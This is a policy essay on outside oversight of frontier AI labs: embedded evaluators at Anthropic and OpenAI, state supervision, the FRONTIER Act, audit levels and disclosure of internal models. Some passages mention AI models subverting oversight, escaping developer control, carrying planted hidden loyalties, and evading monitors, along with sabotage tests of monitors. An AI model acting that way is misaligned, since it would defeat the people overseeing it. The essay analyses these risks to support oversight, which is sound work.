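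OpenAI published its own principles that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. The delay is reasonable for a weakness attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions, because publishing that puts nobody at risk.

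### What the two labs agreed to

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October with six people. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has cautioned that access is not enough, and that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter.

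OpenAI announced four agreements in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the partners as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its own terms, and Mowshowitz quotes many of the others.

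| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six people; four months | Two assessments, the second agreed provisionally | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers, who publish as the work proceeds |
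| What they see | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | The internal activity of models |
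| Subject, and who sets the questions | Safety practices, incidents and training, under the pledge | Apollo's four claims about subversion | METR sets priorities within the chosen run | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Company veto | None over conclusions | None over findings merely because they are unfavourable | Publication follows redaction | None over the text, but no results on internal-only models | Publication follows redaction |
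| Grounds for redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Use of staff conversations | Falls under the general redaction right | Only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI's confirmation process | OpenAI's confirmation process | OpenAI's confirmation process |

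Anthropic lets evaluators in and they can find their questions once they are there, whereas OpenAI settles the questions first and then grants the access each one needs. OpenAI's method exposes fewer secrets and gives each team a clear task. It also brings in four organisations with different skills, as the open letter asked. Outside groups also have some say in the questions. Apollo will test the same four claims it proposed in October, and METR may search the chosen training run for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

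However, each team sees only part of the company. METR's first assessment, for example, would not cover a problem in a smaller training run. Evaluators again have to know in advance where to look, which brings back some of the difficulty METR had with its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Transluce's terms contain the most restrictive rule on publication. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. These are the very systems that embedding is meant to help people understand, and nobody outside can test them. OpenAI does let the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access or redactions. People with authority over the company would learn about a dangerous internal model, but the public would not. Transluce may also disclose which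 requests for further access OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

Both companies can redact more than the open letter would allow. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to remove non-public information covers almost all the evidence. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a company can usually find another reason to keep an embarrassing document confidential, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason led to the redaction.

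Unlike the rest, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The project may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can't rely on it for an independent assessment.

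### What an evaluator may repeat

Employees often know things that no document records, but Apollo Research may publish what they tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo proves it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that a monitor failed to cover anything one group of AI agents did for two weeks in the autumn. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI does, Apollo can report the gap, subject to the usual redactions. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can use the engineer's remark as a tip and look for its own evidence. If the monitoring records contain nothing from those agents for those two weeks, Apollo can publish what it found in the records.

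If the records are missing or outside the access OpenAI granted, Apollo is not allowed to report that the monitor failed. It can still say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, for example by writing that it could not establish whether monitors had covered all internal use. Readers would know that something was unresolved, but not whether there had been a serious failure or an engineer had misremembered.

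The rule has a reasonable purpose. The engineer may be wrong, or may know only part of the story, and a remark in print could reveal who made it. A formal confirmation is also more useful to readers than hearsay, since OpenAI would have to answer for a false one. But OpenAI decides both whether to confirm a remark and which records Apollo can search for proof. The less Apollo can see, the more often it will depend on OpenAI's word, so the rule would do much less harm if evaluators could see what employees see.

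Another restriction may keep such remarks from reaching Apollo at all. OpenAI approves a list of employees the evaluators may talk to. If someone not on the list approaches them, NPR reports, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Under this rule, an engineer who wants to complain about a manager has good reason to stay away. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

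### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Several safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

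Mowshowitz is more generous. He praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He finds it plausible that the programme fulfils the White House Accord, as OpenAI maintains, but not Altman's pledge. Because OpenAI doesn't mention that pledge, he suspects the company is backing away from it.

OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, replied that the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. The company told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Transluce confirms that both sides intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

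This defence is partly right. The open letter concedes that much work remains before embedded evaluation is effective, and a company may sensibly start with a few pilots. But OpenAI already had guidance. The AI Evaluator Forum had published a standard for outside evaluations, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI, and two months earlier the letter had listed minimum conditions for embedding evaluators.

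The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An employee can talk to colleagues without being limited to a list and can follow a problem from one team to another. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then agreed in November to work within a defined scope. It presents the project as a step towards embedded evaluation and regards its right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

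How much the shortfall matters depends on what the evaluators are for. Apollo could still find that OpenAI's training rewarded subversion or that its monitors would miss it, and either finding would be valuable. But four months of work within a set scope cannot show whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to allowing that check because it is broader and has no announced end, though Anthropic too could withdraw access.

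Apollo Research warned in September that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. The published terms deal mainly with access and publication. None requires a lab to delay a training run or withdraw a model in response to evaluators' findings, so the effect of those findings on the lab's decisions will depend on its leaders, its board and public pressure.

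### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

In September, leaders of other labs also called for embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum letter links to public statements by Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as Amodei and Altman. It links to none by anyone at Meta.

Google and Meta both gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which had a one-month assessment window. In May 2026, Apollo Research also tested Meta's Muse Spark model for sabotage and attempts to undermine oversight. The evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI is limited to endorsements or short tests, and it doesn't show whether any of them has since agreed to host a standing team.

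Musk has also suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Reviewers from rival labs would have the expertise, but Curi notes that some people doubt this would work because competition is so fierce. Rivals would also have more use for one another's secrets than a nonprofit evaluator would.

Each lab that admits evaluators makes it easier to check safety claims, whatever the other labs do. But a single lab that nobody can observe may be enough to make the others doubt that everyone is keeping to a slowdown, and voluntary pledges cannot compel a lab that refuses to join. Karpf objects to leaving such matters to the industry at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also sets out the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken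 towards them.

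## The case for supervision under public authority

A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, and may most want to when they find something serious. Supporters of public supervision conclude that the right to look inside an AI lab must come from the state, through a law or at least an official demand. Many also want someone with public authority to act on the findings, which the labs' own agreements do not provide for. Officials have supervised banks and nuclear plants this way for decades, so there is a longer record to learn from than the few months of embedded evaluation at AI labs.

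### What supervisors do

Michael Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes what supervision under public authority would involve. It builds on Peter Wills's legal article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), which defines supervision as powers to gather information combined with wide discretion in using them.

In finance and nuclear power, supervisors can demand almost any company document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They can require employees to discuss business only through company email and phones, so that supervisors can review the records later. Their requests aren't limited to a fixed list, so they must decide what to look into. They usually have similar discretion over penalties. Wills would let AI supervisors forbid, delay, change or reverse the deployment of a model. Bennett warns that without the threat of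 punishment, they could become "well-informed spectators" to a disaster.

Supervision is continuous when information keeps arriving between formal examinations. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading these takes up most of the supervisors' time. Software can monitor standardised data. FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, uses it to screen every US securities transaction for signs of manipulation. Supervisors also make unscheduled inquiries, hold regular meetings with people from the board down to individual specialists, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. At an AI lab, an automated feed might carry warnings from the company's internal monitors, and supervisors conducting an in-depth examination might try to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result.

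Dedicated supervision means that a team works on a single company and gets to know its systems, habits and people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so giving each a team of the same size would take 45 to 120 people. Each company would then have 15 to 20 people assigned to it, compared with the six METR has at Anthropic.

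Bennett treats whether to station supervisors inside a company as a practical choice. The hazards of a nuclear plant are physical, so inspectors need to walk around it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at American plants. Supervisors can read a bank's records from anywhere. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble banking, except when supervisors study a model's weights and internal activity. They should do that at the lab, so that no copy of the weights leaves it.

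A legal right to information can matter more than a place inside the company, although the labs' pledges in the autumn of 2026 made such a place look like the main thing for outsiders to obtain. An official in another city with a legal right to see every monitoring log could learn more than an evaluator who works at the lab but needs approval for each request. Working on site helps mostly with learning what nobody writes down.

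Supervisors probably need more access than Bennett suggests. He thinks they are unlikely to take an interest in training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive. But Anthropic's faulty rewards came from its training setup, and supervisors who never looked at how a lab trains its models would have to rely on the lab's assurance that it had made no such mistake.

### Why so few industries have it

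Dedicated continuous supervision is expensive, and Bennett finds it in full only in finance and nuclear power. In both industries, he says, companies can learn to satisfy a predictable reporting rule while defeating its purpose, and supervisors who may ask for anything are harder to game. The companies are also so complex that a regulator needs permanent staff just to keep up. Conditions can worsen quickly and unpredictably. Accidents do great damage, and there are few enough companies that close supervision is affordable, usually funded by fees the companies pay.

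All of this seems to apply to frontier AI. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so an inspection tied to a product launch could easily have come too late. Bennett admits that politics or the public's fear of nuclear accidents may explain these regimes better than their merits do, which is a weakness in his method. If many more companies learn to build dangerous models, governments may also have to reserve full supervision for the largest and settle for lighter checks on the rest.

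### Leicht's plan for government-backed third parties

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposed a version in September 2026 that needs fewer officials. The US government would put its authority behind third-party evaluators such as METR and secure their access to the labs.

After an incident, the government could send the evaluators into a lab to find out what had happened and what had to change. Between incidents, a few of them would stay at each lab, reading its Slack and logs and asking executives for interviews. They would watch the company as a whole, because a lab may make dangerous decisions about a training run long before it has a product to test. Leicht does not think a six-day visit to OpenAI, at the company's invitation, amounts to a system of governance.

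Leicht gives several reasons for not sending officials. The government lacks the experts, and the administration may not fully trust the office that comes closest to having them. Several departments also want control of AI policy. If one of them built a team and then lost, its expertise might go to waste, whereas outside evaluators could work for whichever department won. Evaluators already know the labs' staff and how they work, while staff might stop talking in a Slack channel if someone from the National Security Agency joined it. He also finds it too intrusive to place officials inside private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does.

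*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from a similar shortage but reaches the opposite conclusion. ARI argues that no independent private market for checking labs exists yet, so the government must do the work first and gradually hand it over to private organisations it has approved. ARI's more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), has the government eventually assign one verifier to each area of risk. ARI is right that METR and a handful of small organisations do not make a market. Leicht largely agrees, and warns that the plan will fail if officials looking for verifiers find only "a few Bay Area researchers in a trenchcoat". But a government office would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably at lower pay.

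Leicht's evaluators could not order a lab to do anything. They would report what they found, and the government would decide whether to act. If a lab seemed close to causing a catastrophe, they would have the number of an official who could intervene.

The plan's legal basis is weak. Leicht would prefer a statute but doubted that Congress would pass one in time, because midterm elections were approaching and a divided government was likely to follow. In the meantime, the White House would tell the labs what it wanted. He expects them to comply, because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings by suing, and Meta and xAI would not risk their relations with the administration. He calls this arrangement objectionable and "not precisely constitutional". Memoranda, contracts, an industry self-regulatory body and finally a law could make it more secure.

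Until there is a law, the White House could drop its demand as easily as it made it, so access would depend on the goodwill of an administration instead of a company. That is still an improvement if the administration wants to know what is happening inside the labs, and it would give evaluators some practice before Congress acts.

Leicht also expects evaluators to become more critical of the labs once they no longer need the labs' invitation. He concedes that friendships and shared habits would remain, so the government would need some experts of its own to oversee the evaluators. This would bring back part of the shortage of experts he set out to avoid, though overseeing a few organisations should take fewer people than overseeing training runs.

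### How much an audit can establish

A legal right of access does not settle how far evaluators should look. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, including its reasoning; a few internal documents | Anything the company deliberately conceals |
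| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and incident history; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, safety-related internal communications, continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware |
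| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The authors stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

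The levels show how demanding Dario Amodei's plan to verify a slowdown would be. Auditors at the second level could confirm that a lab followed its own rules before a release, but could miss a training run the lab hid. At the third level, they could find large hidden runs by accounting for the lab's computing power, but they could expect to find small ones only at the fourth. Six people with employee accounts would not be enough for that, however freely they could talk to staff.

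*Frontier AI Auditing* mainly proposes private auditors, but its upper levels of auditing would be hard to reach without the state. At the third level, someone other than the lab must pay the auditors, and an oversight body must receive unredacted reports. At the fourth, *Frontier AI Auditing* describes government involvement as probably necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

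### Testing a model and entering a company

A government with the right to test a model can run it and measure what it does. A right to enter the company would also let officials see which other models exist, what permissions they have and how managers respond to warnings. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a common mistake it calls "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that the best-known product is under control but misses a riskier internal model. Even a thorough test cannot prevent this if the lab chooses which model to hand over.

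The United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department with fewer than 200 staff, tests models for dangers to national security. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to as well. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often remove their models' safeguards for these evaluations. But a company may withdraw at any time or release a model without submitting it, and CAISI cannot demand documents or block a release.

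State laws are binding but give officials access to much less information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarise their assessments of risk from internal use. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mainly entitle the state to documents that the company writes. A company that lies in them risks a penalty, but officials have no standing right to check the documents by running the model or searching the logs.

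CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* helps explain why. Up to June 2026, the states' more demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. In September, California joined a few states that use independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers within a framework set by the state. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

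The European Union has firmer rights over models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, through an interface or with the source code. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* judges that the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, whereas the Californian and New York laws fully cover only information security. Still, the Act does not provide for a supervisory team that stays with one lab.

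### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a legal right to look inside the largest labs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement that month. Even AI bills that had cleared committee were moving slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

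*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would place its strictest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. It would require each of them to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the company continually, including its internal use of models, and could demand unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The company could impose security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident.

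If an IVO found that an internal model was likely to escape its developer's control and carry out a major cyberattack, and judged the danger imminent, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could challenge an order in court, but defying one could cost it up to $10 million a day. The bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

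The bill would give outside evaluators much stronger rights than any lab has offered, and would connect their findings to a power to order a halt. Its weakness is that each company would hire its own verifier. ARI's plan tries to avoid this by having the government assign some verifiers. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. If the federal office were reluctant to act, states could do little beyond enforcing the federal rules through their attorneys general.

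### Evidence from bank examiners

The best evidence that closer supervision changes what companies do comes from banking. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in their own district, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention where it is among the biggest than a similar bank gets in a district with many larger banks. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less when the industry did badly, yet they grew as fast and were as profitable as the others.

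That comparison cannot rule out other advantages of being large in one's own district. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied something closer to an experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and the number of examinations fell. The savings institutions had not caused the move, and those in the affected district then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere.

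Together the two studies are good evidence that attention from supervisors reduces ordinary financial risk. Neither tests whether examiners need an office inside the bank or shows that supervision prevents rare disasters.

Supervisors have also failed badly. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report drew on staff interviews and described examiners who deferred too much to banks and employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One interviewee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Interviews cannot establish how common this was, but staff had little reason to exaggerate their own institution's faults.

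Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though examiners had noticed many of its problems. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. A congressional hearing in May 2023 was titled "A Failure of Supervision". Tarullo (2026) notes that criticism came from an official of the government's audit office, a representative of the largest banks' trade association and the subcommittee's chair. Access alone is therefore not enough to judge a scheme for supervising AI labs, since supervisors may see a weakness and still not insist that the company fix it.

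### Evidence from nuclear inspectors

The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and limits their stay at one site to seven years so that they remain objective. Because every operating American plant has them, researchers cannot compare plants with and without resident inspectors. The evidence that stationing inspectors on site works is therefore much weaker than the evidence that supervisory attention works in banking.

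At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, resident inspectors missed serious damage, and their agency, the NRC, gave too much weight to the owner's finances. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years with inspectors on site. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost.

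Bennett accepts that regulatory capture is a worse problem under supervision than under most other forms of regulation. Supervisors have wide discretion and use it largely in secret, because companies share more with people who promise confidentiality. Some supervisors hope for a better-paid job at the company they supervise, while others come to think like its staff. Wills recommends moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and having several agencies with overlapping duties. He also recommends that supervisors examine the same question at several companies at once.

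When supervisors rotate out, they take with them knowledge that a dedicated team is meant to build up. Comparing companies seems especially promising for AI. If one lab discovers that it has accidentally put training pressure on its model's written reasoning, a supervisor could immediately check whether other labs have made the same mistake.

### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

Bank and nuclear supervisors can use widely accepted measures of danger, such as a bank's likely losses on a bad day or the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core. There is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is. Bennett thinks this favours flexible supervision over fixed rules, because rules written now would soon be wrong. But the lack of a measure also makes supervisors harder to hold to account. If a bank examiner is too lenient, the bank's losses eventually reveal it, whereas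 an AI supervisor might approve unsafe practices for years before anyone could tell.

The same gap limits how far the banking studies apply to AI labs. Hirtle and her colleagues could compare loans, profits and volatility at many banks over many years, but there are only a few frontier labs, and the most important outcome, a catastrophe, has not happened.

Governments also have more leverage over the older industries. A nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, and banks rely on the state for deposit insurance and emergency loans. In the United States, a developer needs no comparable licence to train a frontier model, so a supervisor's advice would carry less weight unless Congress added a power like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. An AI supervisor would also have to work faster. The Federal Reserve plans its supervision of each large bank yearly, while a lab may train and start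 using several models in that time.

Bank supervisors also learned in 2008 that they can miss dangers that arise between companies when they examine each one separately. They responded with more examinations across several banks and with stress tests, which measure how a bank would cope with trouble elsewhere. AI agents from different labs might one day create similar dangers by interacting, but Bennett considers this too speculative to plan for yet.

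### When the overseer has its own interest in the models

The US government is a large customer of the labs it would supervise. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that this gives the executive branch a conflict of interest. Officials would readily search a model for hidden loyalty to its developer or a foreign state, but they would have no such incentive to look for hidden loyalty to themselves.

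An administration would also have the means to obtain a hidden loyalty. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs worth up to $200 million each. The executive branch also controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might bias its models in the administration's favour without being asked, hoping to win a contract or faster approval. Dillingham and colleagues give no example of an administration requesting a hidden loyalty, but other events show how much pressure one can apply. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The White House also pushed out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, reportedly because of his connection to the company.

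Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised it on science. The team would test the models the government uses and report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until then, they urge independent researchers to test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. Their own evidence suggests that testing only the commercial versions would catch little. In one experiment they describe, auditors uncovered a goal planted in a model only when they had its weights and training data, and a team that could only query the model failed. Checking for hidden loyalties therefore requires the deep access that labs are least likely to give researchers without legal backing.

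Leicht would put third-party evaluators between officials and the labs, making it harder for an official to interfere with a model directly. But the White House would still decide when to call on the evaluators and what to do with their reports. Leicht admits that people who distrust the administration will be less comfortable with his plan than with a proper legal framework. The FRONTIER Act would spread power more widely. State attorneys general could choose to receive the verifiers' reports, Congress would learn of every emergency order, and a court could overturn one. However, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could favour those unlikely to embarrass it.

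The labs still need supervision, because a developer can also plant a loyalty to itself, and the executive branch has good reason to catch that. The objection is to having only one overseer. A team under Congress would be a useful second overseer for hidden loyalties. It could expose a loyalty to the president but could not order the lab to remove it, because enforcing the law falls to the executive. It would have to rely on publicity, the courts and Congress's control over spending.

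## The case for disclosing selected facts and keeping the rest closed

Anyone who can read a lab's files can leak them, including evaluators and officials. Supporters of limited disclosure would therefore keep most files closed. The lab would answer a list of safety questions at regular intervals, publish the harmless answers, and give the rest to a regulator or a trusted third party in confidence.

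### Why a lab might answer questions but keep its files

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose each person who knows a training method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 100 people know it, the chance that it leaks that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is about 63%. This is a strong argument against publishing the method or showing it to hundreds of inspectors, but a weak one against a small embedded team, because adding six evaluators to 1,000 employees raises the chance only from 63.2% to 63.5%. The evaluators would make much difference only if they were far more likely than staff to leak, or saw far more secrets.

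A leaked method also helps rivals catch up. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions from METR's November 2026 report, telling METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic profits from staying ahead, so it would want this secrecy in any case, but a lab with rivals close behind also has less time to be careful.

Leaks could do even more damage during a slowdown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that labs under a limit on new models would still have reason to look for better training methods. They would build up a stock of unused methods that someone could leak or steal. A foreign government that obtained these methods could use them at once, while the labs that discovered them held back. Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, and his co-authors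 would rather limit the research itself than make labs more secretive.

Supporters can also argue that most public decisions depend on a few facts. A legislator considering a rule on human review of AI-written code needs to know how much of that code people review now, and reading the code would not tell her. If every lab answers the same question using the same method, she can compare them, which would be harder with reports from evaluators who had different access at each company.

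### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their list covers every model that does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Unlike Stix and colleagues, they include models the public can also use, because a lab may rely on those for much of its research.

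Their fifteen questions fall into four categories.

| Category | What the lab would report | What outsiders could learn | Risks of disclosure and proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on tests of AI research skill; their share of the computing power the lab spends on running models | Sudden jumps in ability; how fast the lab is automating its research | Rivals may learn of a new training run, or speed up when they see computing power shift to internal work. The lab can delay publication, give rough ratios, or tell only regulators |
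| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | How much harm a failure could do | Rivals may learn about working methods, and the public may be alarmed. The lab can publish a summary and give third parties the details |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitors and controls exist; how the lab tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment | Whether the safeguards match the danger, and where they are weak | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn to evade the safeguards. The lab can keep the details confidential |
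| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; rules for staff; which behaviours the lab watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices | Whether a few people control powerful systems; whether staff can raise concerns | The lab may look bad, or avoid examining itself closely. Third parties can agree to keep their reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues think a lab can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without helping anyone attack the model, but that describing a particular monitor may show people how to get past it. They are less confident that a lab can avoid embarrassment. Summaries can limit the damage to its public reputation, but nothing can stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. They think the lab still gains from learning of a weakness before it causes an accident.

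Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities for labs unwilling to answer everything: which worrying behaviours the lab watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. A lab could answer the first three in general terms, but the fourth is harder to answer vaguely because it requires a number.

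They want labs to report every 90 days, or sooner if the use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report over a chapter in a system card, because a lab may use a model for months on work unrelated to a product launch. Most of the work would come at the start, when the lab has to inventory its internal models. After that, it could reuse material it already prepares for system cards and for the confidential summaries that California requires.

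The weak point of this case is verification. Charnock and colleagues concede that a lab could understate its risks if nobody can check, but think it has little incentive to mislead, because its written answers could be held against it later. This seems optimistic, since that can happen only if someone discovers that the answers were misleading, and the evidence is inside the lab.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

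Several of these questions concern how much of its own research a lab has handed over to AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for this, covering how much of the work AI does, how fast the technology is advancing as a result, and whether people can still supervise the research. For supervision, they use the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers better tools and more time to check results, or widen it by producing more code than anyone can read.

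They rate how hard each metric would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | How a lab would collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Run standard tests | High | Low |
| Staff views on productivity | Survey researchers regularly | High | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Software sorts what they do on screen | Moderate | Low to moderate |
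| Strength of oversight | Tell a model to sabotage test projects and count how often monitors catch it | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-written work | Sample code and analyses, and record errors and the level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts at subversion | Record each incident, its severity and how staff found it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
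| AI's part in major decisions | Survey staff whenever they approve a large training run or a release | Low to moderate | High |

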